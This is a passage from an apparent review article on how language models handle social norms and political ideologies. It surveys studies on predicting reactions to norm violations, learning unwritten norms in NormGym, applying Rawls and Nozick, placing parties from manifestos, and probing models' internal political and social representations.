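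People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes the two countries especially useful to compare. None of the models reproduced the differences between them, in English or in Arabic. Switching to Arabic may lead a model to answer in a generally more "Arabic" way without giving it any information about how Algerians and Saudis differ.

### How people react when someone breaks a norm

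Researchers call expectations about how people will react to a breach of a social norm second-order norms, or metanorms. If a man takes credit for a colleague's work, anyone in the office can see that this is wrong, but the reaction is harder to predict and depends on who is watching. His brother may confront him, the woman at the next desk may tell a friend over lunch, and a visitor will probably say nothing.

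Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 everyday norm violations, originally from Reddit. They asked 871 Americans how the person responsible would feel, and how close friends or relatives, looser acquaintances and strangers would and should react. The researchers then put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

People expected restraint, especially in more distant relationships. They chose "do nothing" in 22 per cent of answers about close friends and family, 38 per cent about acquaintances and 60 per cent about strangers. The share of answers predicting a direct verbal or physical confrontation fell across the same groups, from 35 per cent to 12.5 per cent and then 8 per cent.

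The models expected far more gossip and verbal confrontation than people did, though the commercial models shifted towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models were also less likely than people to expect those close to an offender to feel shame or guilt themselves, as a mother might if her son stole from a neighbour. These feelings made up about 19 per cent of the emotions people expected from close observers, compared with 4 to 11 per cent in the models' answers.

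One likely cause is that people post about someone shouting at a queue-jumper, but not about the more common case where everyone sighs and looks at their phones. Kept promises are hard to learn about from text for the same reason. Rai and colleagues also suggest that post-training may reward decisive moral verdicts. They tested no base models, so they cannot tell which stage of training is responsible.

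The models' answers also varied less than people's, clustering around moderate levels of emotion. Some of this is expected when a study compares hundreds of people with a single system that has no assigned character, though post-training can also narrow a model's answers.

The human answers are also expectations, not observations of what bystanders did. At least three people rated each scenario, which is a small minimum. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If so, people in real offices are even more forgiving than the participants thought, and the models' predictions are less accurate than the comparison suggests. Economic games, in which players can pay to punish one another, provide evidence about actual punishment. In practice, someone who asks a chatbot how her friends will react to a broken promise may expect an argument that won't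 happen.

### Learning a norm nobody has written down

People have written a lot about church services and job interviews, so a model can do well on all of these tests by drawing on that writing. A newcomer to a workplace also has to learn rules that nobody has written down, such as which chair belongs to the senior night nurse. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to learn such unwritten rules.

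The setting is a simple grid representing a place such as a café. The model controls a newcomer with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Between five and nine scripted characters go about their own business. Everyone is subject to a hidden norm, and a red cross visible to all appears on anyone who breaks it. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary. They include leaving by the left-hand door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a zigzag and sitting according to shirt colour.

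The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the norm is. It then has to use its final belief, without revising it, in new episodes designed so that taking the shortest route breaks the norm. An attempt succeeds only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0. No smaller open model exceeded 4 per cent. Most of the difficulty lay in working out the norm, rather than in obeying it or getting around the café. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 90.7 per cent when it was told the norm, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals. Models that worked out the norm could usually apply it elsewhere, and Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3 per cent of episodes when the layout was new.

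The models learned mainly from their own penalties, less from penalties given to other characters, and almost nothing from watching characters behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that moving within six squares of someone from another group was forbidden. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves without penalty, but the model dropped this rule only when it received a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

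The design of the test may account for part of this. A model could see only the last ten steps and a permanent record of violations, so evidence of acceptable behaviour kept disappearing. A penalty for one's own move is also unusually informative, because a newcomer generally moves in ways it believes the norm allows, and a penalty shows at once that the belief is wrong. But neither point explains the result very well given that there were 173 unpenalised moves, about thirty of which were in view at any time if they were spread evenly.

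The researchers recruited 50 people, mainly to check that the puzzles were solvable. The human success rate of 88 per cent uses the best performance on each of 25 norms. It therefore does not show how well an ordinary person would do, or that people in general beat Claude Opus 5 by 33 points. The test probably also understates how capable models would be in a real café, where a local rule about queueing usually resembles queueing rules elsewhere and a newcomer can ask someone.

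Unlike tests of familiar norms, NormGym distinguishes having absorbed a society's written account of its norms from being able to learn a new norm from how people behave. Li and colleagues tried to teach a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn new norms this way by having it practise choosing permitted actions and judging whether other characters' actions broke the norm. Its success rate on norms it had not practised rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching the other characters.

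## Tests of political concepts and ideologies

Two politicians can both campaign for liberty but want opposite policies. One means the freedom to develop one's character and talents, and wants better schools for everyone. The other means the freedom to accumulate property without limit, and wants to cut the taxes that pay for schools.

In *Political Philosophy and Ideology* (2018), the political theorist Michael Freeden explains such cases by describing an ideology as a cluster of concepts that give one another meaning. On his account, liberalism combines liberty with individuality and human development, while socialism combines equality with sociability, well-being and labour. The meaning of each concept depends on which others are close to it and how much weight each one has. Freeden divides an ideology's concepts into core, adjacent and peripheral ones, according to *Rooms with shifting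 views* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of one of his earlier books.

An ideology also settles what a contested word means for its followers. Freeden calls this "decontesting" the word, and he thinks philosophers do it as much as politicians. When John Rawls wrote that justice is the first virtue of social institutions, he ranked one value above others, as Patrick Henry did when he demanded liberty or death. A test can therefore use a philosopher's theory in place of an ideology.

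Someone who understood an ideology in this sense could define its main words and also say which of two concepts takes priority when they conflict. She could apply its arrangement of concepts to a case its followers had never discussed, and would notice when a speaker slipped in an idea from a rival ideology. She could also predict how a liberal's view of taxes would change if he came to care more about welfare and less about markets.

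### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

Asghari and Biały (2025), in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested whether models could apply two theories of justice to an unfamiliar case. John Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. He thinks they would choose equal basic liberties and allow inequalities only if everyone had a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the worst-off gained as much as possible (the "difference principle"). Robert Nozick starts from individual rights and considers a distribution just, however unequal, if people acquired and transferred their holdings justly and put right any past injustice.

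The researchers described a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape can influence how many angles it has. The researchers asked each of seven models how to make this world just, first according to Rawls and then according to Nozick.

The test makes sense only if the models' training data covered the two philosophers. To check this, Asghari and Biały measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A score of 1 means that the model predicted every word with certainty. The opening of the US Declaration of Independence scored 1.3 to 1.5, and a remark by one of their colleagues scored 140 to 260. A famous passage by Rawls scored 2.3 to 4.0, one by Nozick scored 3.2 to 13.9, and less famous passages by both scored between 20 and 46. The famous passages were evidently in the training data, though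 perhaps only as quotations. For technical reasons, the researchers could measure only four of the seven models, and these did not include the model that later did best on the test.

They then graded the answers as they would students' essays, on whether a model recalled the theory, applied it to the shapes, and reflected on its own answer.

| Model | Rawls: recall | Rawls: application | Nozick: recall | Nozick: application | Reflection |
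|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-preview | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gemma-2-27B | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | partly | no | no | no |

QwQ-32B-preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was the only model to do well on everything. In its answer about Rawls, it compared angles to natural talents, which nobody chooses. It first proposed compensating the shapes with many angles, then noted that Rawls permits advantages that help the worst-off. Triangles might therefore keep their easy access to the council if they used it to improve the lives of pentagons and hexagons.

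This is a good answer, but a stricter examiner might object to it because seats on the council are positions of power, and Rawls requires a fair opportunity to reach such positions as well as benefits for the worst-off. The passages that Asghari and Biały quote rely only on the benefits. In Freeden's terms, QwQ had the right concepts but may have given one of them too much weight.

QwQ first suggested that Nozick would want equal opportunities for all shapes, which sounds more like Rawls. It then wrote that an unequal council might be just as long as nobody's rights were violated. It also wrote that it was "a bit stuck", because Nozick's theory is about holdings and transactions. That was a reasonable response, since the shapes did not acquire their angles from anyone, fairly or unfairly.

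Smaller models mixed up Rawls's and Nozick's theories. Qwen2.5-7B credited Nozick with "justice as fairness" and the difference principle, both Rawls's ideas. Llama-3.1-8B attributed to Nozick the rule that the worst-off should be made as well off as possible, the kind of principle he wrote his book to oppose. These mistakes matter more than forgetting a book title because they attribute a central concept of one theory to its main rival.

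Both of these models also misread the scenario, assuming that shapes with few angles were the disadvantaged ones. In Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884), a shape's rank in society rises with its number of sides. Asghari and Biały had searched the web for either philosopher together with geometric shapes and found nothing relevant, but the models' training data may still have included something similar to part of the scenario. Nobody has checked whether the novel caused the mistake.

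The grades are a weak basis for ranking the models. Asghari and Biały did the grading themselves, on a single scenario, and they gave Llama-3.1-8B full marks for applying Rawls although Qwen2.5-7B lost marks after the same misreading. They used a setting that lets a model's answers vary between attempts, but published only one set of grades. The prompt did not ask for reflection, so QwQ's lead in the reflection column may show only that its developers had trained it to reason at length. Without that column, Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model from Google, ties with QwQ despite some minor errors. Asghari and Biały admit that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points. All seven models date from 2024, so their failures are little evidence of how current models would perform.

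The results show that a model's ability to describe a theory can differ from its ability to apply it. Gemma-2-27B described Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly, while Llama-3.3-70B did the reverse. A test of definitions alone would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

A stronger version of the test would use many scenarios and change one feature at a time. For example, if the shapes could sell their angles to one another, Nozick's rules about transfers would apply, and a voluntary sale would make an unequal council much easier to defend under his theory. The sale would do little to justify the council under Rawls's theory. A model that understood both theories should therefore change its answer about Nozick much more than its answer about Rawls.

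### Placing parties by what they write

Political scientists often need to know where a party stands on an issue such as immigration. They can ask experts, which is expensive, or count words in the party's manifesto, which loses most of the meaning. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) explain why they used language models instead by comparing Marx's remark that capital lives like a vampire by sucking living labour with a British Liberal Democrat promise to consult on a "genuine Living Wage". Both are pro-worker, but any reader can tell that Marx's remark is more radical.

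The study used 235 party manifestos in 21 languages. For each manifesto, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a short English summary of what it said on each of six issues. Each model then scored all the summaries from 1 to 7, once without examples and once with them, giving up to 18 scores per party and issue. The researchers compared the average scores with surveys in which specialists had placed the same parties.

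Experts disagree with one another, so even a perfect reader would not match them exactly. To estimate how close a match was possible, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split one survey's experts in half and compared the halves. They also reran the whole analysis three months later. The figures are correlations.

| Issue | Models and experts, original run | Models and experts, repeat run | Half of the experts and the other half |
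|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social lifestyle | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

On most issues the models agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Three open models gave similar results. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) describes a related project in which GPT-based models compared European parties two at a time and also produced scales close to the experts'.

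The poor result on decentralisation is evidence that the models scored what the parties had written, rather than repeating what they had learned about each party in training. Hardly any manifesto opposes giving power to the regions, because doing so is unpopular, but experts know that some parties do oppose it. If the models had been repeating what they had learned, they should have done better here.

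Benoit and colleagues also removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so the scores did not depend on GPT-4o recognizing party names in the summaries. But the models had written the summaries from full manifestos that included the names, so remembered knowledge about the parties could still have influenced what the summaries said.

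When a manifesto did not mention an issue, Claude's and Gemini's summaries usually stated this, whereas GPT-4o's tended to add what the party's general ideology suggested. GPT-4o's summaries left 9 per cent of scores missing, compared with 21 per cent for Claude's and 16 per cent for Gemini's. A person who understands an ideology can fill such gaps from the rest of it, but so could someone who knew only that parties holding certain positions usually hold certain others.

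Models might achieve some of these results from a general impression of whether a party is left-wing or right-wing, because many parties lean the same way on several issues. The best evidence against this would come from parties that combine left-wing and right-wing positions, such as a Polish party that favours generous welfare and opposes abortion. If models place these parties as accurately as the rest, they must be judging the issues separately.

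The researchers also used the models to score 23 coalition agreements, for which no expert ratings exist. Theories of coalition government predict that the agreed policy will lie between the positions of the member parties, since otherwise all of them could gain by moving it. The models' estimates fitted this prediction in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for estimates made by labelling and counting sentences by hand. Decentralisation was again the exception: the hand-coded estimates fitted in 61 per cent of cases and the models' in 43 per cent. This is evidence that the models' scores are more plausible than the hand-coded ones overall, though a coalition can have reasons for an agreement outside the range of its members' positions.

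Benoit and colleagues say that by "understanding" they do not mean anything like human cognition. Their prompts also described in a few sentences what each of the seven scores meant, so the models had to recognise a position already defined for them. This requires a good grasp of what political prose says, but not the ability to work out what an ideology implies for a new case.

### Guessing a person's party

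A model can also learn which opinions, tastes and turns of phrase go with which party. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B read what Americans had written online and guess whether they were Republicans or Democrats. The data included arguments by 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users. The researchers labelled the Reddit users by whether they were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

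The researchers used F1 scores, where guessing would get about 0.5 and perfect answers would get 1. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on single Debate.org texts and 0.62 on Reddit, where a "text" was everything a user had written in one forum. It did much better when the researchers combined several texts by the same person and relied on the guesses the model reported being most confident in. With this method, it scored 0.80 on Reddit comments outside politics and 0.83 on political ones. On Debate.org, it scored 0.69 on texts outside politics and 0.75 on political ones.

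Arguments about religion on Debate.org, with a score of 0.74, were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics. Science and health came next, while sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. The words that made the models confident included "abortion" and "taxes", but also "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla".

Lee and colleagues describe this as exploiting "socio-cultural correlates", and their main concern is privacy. The result is limited evidence that models understand political concepts. Someone who knows that Taylor Swift fans in the United States tend to vote Democratic can guess a fan's vote without knowing what Democrats believe or why. Arguments about religion may be different, because a person's reasons for a view on abortion can also be reasons for a vote. The scores do not distinguish guesses based on such reasons from guesses based only on correlations.

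Scholars of ideology face a similar difficulty with people. Joseph and colleagues note that most empirical research links two attitudes when survey respondents who hold one tend to hold the other. They think an ideology also has a vertical structure, in which attitudes rest on beliefs and beliefs rest on reasons. In their example, someone wants to change policing because she believes that the justice system targets people of colour, and she believes this partly because black defendants are less likely to get bail. Learning that the bail figures were wrong would give her a reason to reconsider. Liking Taylor Swift might also correlate with a view on taxes, but news about Swift would give a fan no reason to change that view. Researchers could therefore test a model by changing a fact that only one ideology relies on and checking whether the predicted attitudes that depend on it change while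 the others stay the same.

*We Demand Justice!* (Pujari, Wu and Goldwasser, 2023) presents a test that partly separates meaning from correlation, using vague messages by American politicians. "Thoughts and prayers" after a mass shooting, for instance, usually expresses sympathy when a Republican writes it and sarcasm about the lack of gun control when a Democrat does. In one item, a Republican writes "First, but not the last" as the United States leaves the Paris climate agreement. The correct reading is that the administration will make more welcome changes like this. One wrong option concerns a different event, another describes the withdrawal as a step backwards, and a third expresses a view the Republican would share but which does not fit the words.

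That third kind of option identifies a system that has learned only which party holds which opinion. People did much better on the task than the models, though the best-known of these models was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

### What "liberal" means, and to whom

Many British liberals of the 1840s opposed laws to limit factory hours as interference with free contracts. Sixty years later a Liberal government introduced old-age pensions. In American politics today a "liberal" is usually someone on the left, while the French "libéral" more often suggests free markets. Freeden's account makes sense of these differences. The word "liberty" stayed near the centre of liberalism, but liberalism has developed in different directions for well over a century as liberals gave more or less weight to markets or welfare.

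The scoring instructions in the manifesto study used one of these senses, defining a "very liberal" party as one that fully supports abortion rights and LGBTQ+ rights, including marriage equality. This definition is clear and useful for recent elections. But 24 of the 235 manifestos date from 1989, when no country allowed same-sex couples to marry, so a party that was very liberal by the standards of its time might not have mentioned same-sex marriage. A free-market party could also call itself liberal throughout its manifesto without meeting the definition, so a reader has to ignore the label to score the manifesto correctly.

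*Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model*, a 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, suggests that models are bad at tracking how the meanings of words shift over time. It starts from the historian Quentin Skinner, who warned in 1969 against reading past thinkers as if they were answering today's questions. The essay argues that models may keep only "the coarse, present meaning" of a word. A model might read "rights" in John Locke as if he meant the kind of rights set out in the Geneva Conventions. The reasons the essay gives are that most training text is recent, that nothing in pretraining marks the order in which people wrote it, that multilingual models save space by using shared representations for similar words in different languages, and that post-training rewards whatever people now regard as helpful and harmless.

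These reasons are not conclusive. Old texts contain plenty of clues to their date, and a model predicts the next word better if it uses them. Different words tend to follow "liberal" in a speech about the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on grain, than in a post about an American senator. A model that completely merged the two meanings would predict both texts worse. The greater risk is that a model defaults to the most common meaning when a question gives no date or country. Similarly, the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested mostly defaulted to American manners when a prompt named no society.

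The essay's own evidence is an anecdote. Its author asked AI systems to explain why anyone would cross the sea in an open boat, in terms a Viking would have understood, and their answers were full of Romantic ideas about sublime nature. Underwood and colleagues ran a larger test of writing in period voices, and recent models did fairly well on it, despite some exaggeration. However, that test covered many subjects and did not isolate political words.

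Differences between languages are also easy to miss. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) argues that a system can do well on general multilingual benchmarks while confusing political concepts from different countries, because those benchmarks do not check whether the concepts keep their meaning. For example, an ordinary test would accept "liberal" as a translation of the French "libéral", but an American reader may then mistake the speaker's position on taxes. Benoit and colleagues' results tended to get worse when they had manifestos translated into English before summarising them. The translations may have lost political meaning, but they did not isolate the cause.

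A direct test would change only the date and place of a sentence. For example, "As a liberal, I cannot vote for this limit on working hours" would be natural from a politician in Manchester in 1847 but puzzling from one in Boston today. A model that understands the word "liberal" should be able to explain the first politician's reasons without apologizing for them, and should ask what the second one means.

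### Understanding an ideology and leaning towards one

Most research on the politics of language models is about which way they lean, and it is easily mistaken for research on what they understand. Understanding an ideology is different from supporting it. A historian can understand fascism and detest it, and a party member can vote for his party for forty years without being able to explain why its principles belong together.

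Researchers often measure a model's political leaning with questionnaires written for people. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) takes one statement from the IDRlabs Ideologies Test, that owning private property, including land, businesses and stocks, is a basic human right. A model's agreement shows which side it took, but not whether it knows why Nozick would agree, or why Rawls counts personal property among the basic liberties but not the ownership of businesses. A model that declines to answer may know both reasons, because its developers may have trained it to keep out of political disputes.

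Questionnaires have trouble measuring even a model's political leaning. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) notes that the order of the options can affect a model's choice and that answers are inconsistent, especially on controversial topics. It concludes that such tests may poorly reflect how models behave in ordinary use, where people rarely ask them to agree or disagree with a slogan. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that there is no agreed neutral point from which to measure bias. Political scientists therefore usually describe an ideology by its pattern of positions rather than its distance from neutrality.

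*PoliticsBench* (2026) uses 20 role-play scenarios instead of slogans, on subjects such as forming a union at work. Each has four stages that put increasing pressure on the model to take a stand, and other models rate which values it expresses and how firmly it commits to them. This is closer to ordinary use, but it still measures political leaning rather than understanding. A model that always sides with the weaker party could score as a committed egalitarian even if it couldn't identify what an egalitarian should do when two weak parties want the same thing.

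The same questions can test understanding if the researcher assigns the ideology, because a good answer is then what a follower of that ideology would say. In *Political Plasticity* (2026), models receive an instruction that biases them towards an ideology and then answer yes or no to 20 questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. But a model can get yes-or-no questions right with little understanding. For example, one that had learned only that libertarians want less government could answer most of the libertarian questions correctly, but that rule would not help it when two libertarians disagreed about patents, which one might regard as property and the other as a government monopoly.

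A model's political leaning can still interfere with its understanding. It might explain one side's view in words that side would accept, and the other side's in words only opponents use. Researchers could test for this by asking libertarians and egalitarians to judge, without knowing the source, whether an account of their own view was written by someone who shares it. If a model convinced the egalitarians but not the libertarians, its understanding would be uneven, whatever it scored on a questionnaire.

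## What is found inside the models

An enormous lookup table like the one Moore imagined could pass any question-and-answer test without representing the people or parties in the questions. To find out whether a language model works differently, researchers examine the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it.

A model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers use them to compute the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Anyone who can download a model can record its activations or change them while the model is running. Outsiders cannot do this with most commercial models, so nearly all of the evidence comes from open models, many of them small.

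### How researchers look inside

A linear probe tests whether activations carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a politician's tweet came from a Republican. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They run many labelled tweets through the model and record the activations h at one layer, usually for the last token.
2. They fit the formula p = σ(w·h + b) to the labels, without changing the model itself.
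3. They check its predictions on tweets they had left out of step 2.

Here p is the probability that the tweet is Republican. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, with h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. The total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives an 82 per cent chance that the tweet is Republican. The weights also define a direction, and p rises as h moves along it.

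An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, an expert may be able to tell from a woman's accent where she grew up, even if her childhood has nothing to do with what she is saying. A probe with thousands of weights and few examples can also succeed by luck, so careful researchers refit it to shuffled labels to see how well it does when the labels are unrelated to the examples.

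Steering tests whether a direction can affect what the model writes. As the model generates text, researchers replace h with h + αw and compare the outputs at different values of α. In the example above, α = 1 changes h to (3.5, 0) and p to 0.99. If the model's sentences about taxes become more Republican as α rises and more Democratic as it falls, the direction influences the output. But a large change to h may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so steering cannot show that the model relies on this direction in normal use.

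Localisation with ablation can test whether a model relies on particular units (individual activations at particular layers) for an ability. Researchers give the model target items that require the ability and similar control items that don't. They find the units that respond most differently to the two sets, set those units to zero, and test the model again. Because removing any part of a network may do damage, they also run a separate test with an equal number of units disabled that responded alike to both sets. If the model does worse without the selected units than without the others, it was relying on them. What the selected units do can still be unclear, because other abilities may depend on them too.

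### Beliefs and implied meanings

If a dinner guest asks whether anyone is cold, he probably wants somebody to close the window. Understanding his hint requires some idea of what he wants, just as predicting where he will look for his keys requires some idea of what he believes. In people, the brain regions that support these two abilities overlap. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models also use shared mechanisms for both. They use "social world models" to mean representations of mental states that a model reuses across tasks.

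They first gave 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about implied meaning. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the two kinds of question was 0.68. Some of this could be due to size, because larger models tend to be better at everything. But a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its implied-meaning score better than two tests of general language ability did, so language skill alone is unlikely to explain the correlation. General reasoning ability still could.

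The researchers then used four sets of items, or "localiser suites", adapted from brain-imaging studies, to look for the relevant units. The sets cover false beliefs and desires, what speakers mean by a remark, beliefs about other players in economic games, and intentions in moral decisions. GPT-5 wrote 1,400 new items across the four sets to make it less likely that the models had already seen them. In one item, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro, and Ben frowns and rejects it. The target question is what Ben evidently believes, which is that Nora is trying to cheat him. The control question is how much money he will have. Both questions follow the same story, so a unit that responds differently to them cannot simply be responding to the topic.

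In 20 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the suites, separately and in combination, to select units in eight ways, never choosing more than 1 per cent of a model's units at a time. On average, disabling the selected units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and implied meaning more than disabling the control units did.

However, disabling the selected units did only slightly more damage than disabling the control units. On the scale of the statistical analysis, it lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on implied meaning, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than disabling the control units did. Roughly three-quarters of the damage therefore seems to have come from disabling that many units, regardless of which ones.

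Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared machinery "suggestive", and a stronger word would be hard to justify. Disabling the selected units did not clearly reduce scores on the general language tests, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that scores on implied meaning fell more. Disabling the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are, about as much as it harmed performance on the social tasks. When Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer, a reader has to keep track of the keys before working out what Tom believes. The shared units may track objects in this way, whether or not they also represent mental states.

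The results also depended heavily on how the researchers chose the units. Only three of the eight methods, based on the suites about false beliefs and economic games, did clearly or almost clearly more damage than the controls on both kinds of task. The suite about speakers' intentions should have been especially relevant to implied meaning, but it did not have the predicted effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

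### Political directions

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, searched three 7-billion-parameter chat models (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna) for a direction that runs from liberal to conservative. They had each model begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians, giving it little more than the politician's name. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. The probes predicted the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

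The best probe in each model ranked politicians it had not been fitted on, and its ranking had a correlation of about 0.85 with their real order. With shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15, so the probes were detecting real information.

That information may be little more than party membership. If two parties are the same size and their scores don't overlap, ranking politicians by party alone gives a rank correlation of about 0.87. American parties in recent Congresses come close to meeting both conditions. The main reported correlation therefore doesn't show that the models can tell a moderate Republican from a radical one.

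A second test provides better evidence of a general political direction. Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, while the models wrote as 400 different news outlets. Averaging the 32 best probes in each model gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political slant. News outlets have no congressional voting scores, so recall of such scores can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may still work badly in countries with less polarised politics. Nourji (2026) has extended this kind of probing to the European Parliament, which has more than two camps and where a simple split between parties would explain less.

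Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. A probe at layer 18 was tested differently. Given one random tweet from each party, it gave the Republican one the higher value 94.5 per cent of the time. Probes on the first few layers did little better than chance, and accuracy rose gradually before levelling off from about layer 14.

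Tam warns that the probe's score and the model's score measure different things. If the probe's values for each party follow a bell curve, a probe this good would label roughly 85 per cent of single tweets correctly, which is a fairer figure to compare with the model's 64.4. The probe was also trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without any examples. The gap shows that the model contained information about the tweets that the direct question failed to draw out, but part of the probe's accuracy comes from its own training.

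A single left-right direction leaves out parties that combine left-wing and right-wing positions. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for four directions: equality to markets, internationalism to nationalism, liberty to authority, and progress to tradition. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and fitted probes to eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The best probes averaged between 92 and 96 per cent accuracy, depending on the model.

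A single left–right probe did nearly as well on statements of this kind. It was less accurate on statements from political questionnaires, which differed in style, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. With one of the methods Hu and colleagues used, the directions for economic equality and civil authority were very similar in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, with a correlation of 0.85, although the first counts as left-wing and the second as right-wing. By a late layer the correlation was −0.17.

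This suggests that a model separates political ideas as it processes a text, rather than placing everything on one scale. But each of the four dimensions had statements about its own subjects, such as taxes for the economic one and abortion for the civil one, which could partly explain why the directions differ.

### Frames and viewpoints

According to the linguist George Lakoff, people often think of the nation as a family, so their ideas about parenting influence their politics. A "strict father" frame emphasises discipline and authority, and a "nurturing parent" frame emphasises care. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, had GPT-4 and four small open models write or quote passages that evoked such frames. Human annotators accepted 24 of the 27 passages for the nurturing parent and 19 of the 27 for the strict father. The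 larger open model Llama 3 70B also recognised both frames in every passage the researchers used to test for them.

They then looked for the frames at layer 17 of the smaller Llama 3 8B. A probe limited to one of the model's 4,096 activations reached an F1 score of 0.81 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent. These scores are high, but the held-out data for each frame contained only about 16 texts. The probes also compared each frame with control texts that evoked neither, so a unit that responded to any story about parents and children might have scored well. Asghari and Nenno suggest that the model may have used shortcuts such as words about punishment or care. A much better test would compare strict fathers directly with nurturing parents in stories without those words.

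Freeden's account of ideology suggests looking at how concepts relate to one another, which a probe for one concept cannot measure. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) comes closer to measuring these relations. It prompts models to adopt liberal or conservative viewpoints and compares how they represent the 10,000 most common English words. Representations consistent with the assigned viewpoint appeared only in the second half of the layers. This fits the idea that a model first processes a word's general meaning and then adjusts it to the speaker, though other explanations are possible.

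### Human wellbeing in embeddings

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) was an early attempt to find a human value, wellbeing, inside language models. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole pieces of text. The test data were pairs of scenarios ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt her gums.

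The researchers put both scenarios into a prompt in each order, took the difference between the two embeddings, and found the single direction along which these differences varied most. They did not fit a probe to the human rankings, which they used only to decide which end of this direction was the pleasant one. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this direction correctly identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. BERT-large, an older model trained on the full set of rankings, scored 74.6.

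Pleasantness was evidently a prominent feature of these embeddings, but 73.7 per cent was the best result from many combinations of models and prompts, and the prompts often mentioned pleasantness. Larger models did not always do better. The direction might also reflect how cheerful or gloomy the language is, since *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports a single direction for positive and negative sentiment in a range of models. A fairer test of wellbeing would include scenarios in which pleasantness and wellbeing differ, such as a painful operation that cures somebody.

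The result also does not show that a model reduces all values to one scale. The rankings measured only pleasantness, so finding a direction that matched them could not show whether the model also represented loyalty or fairness separately.

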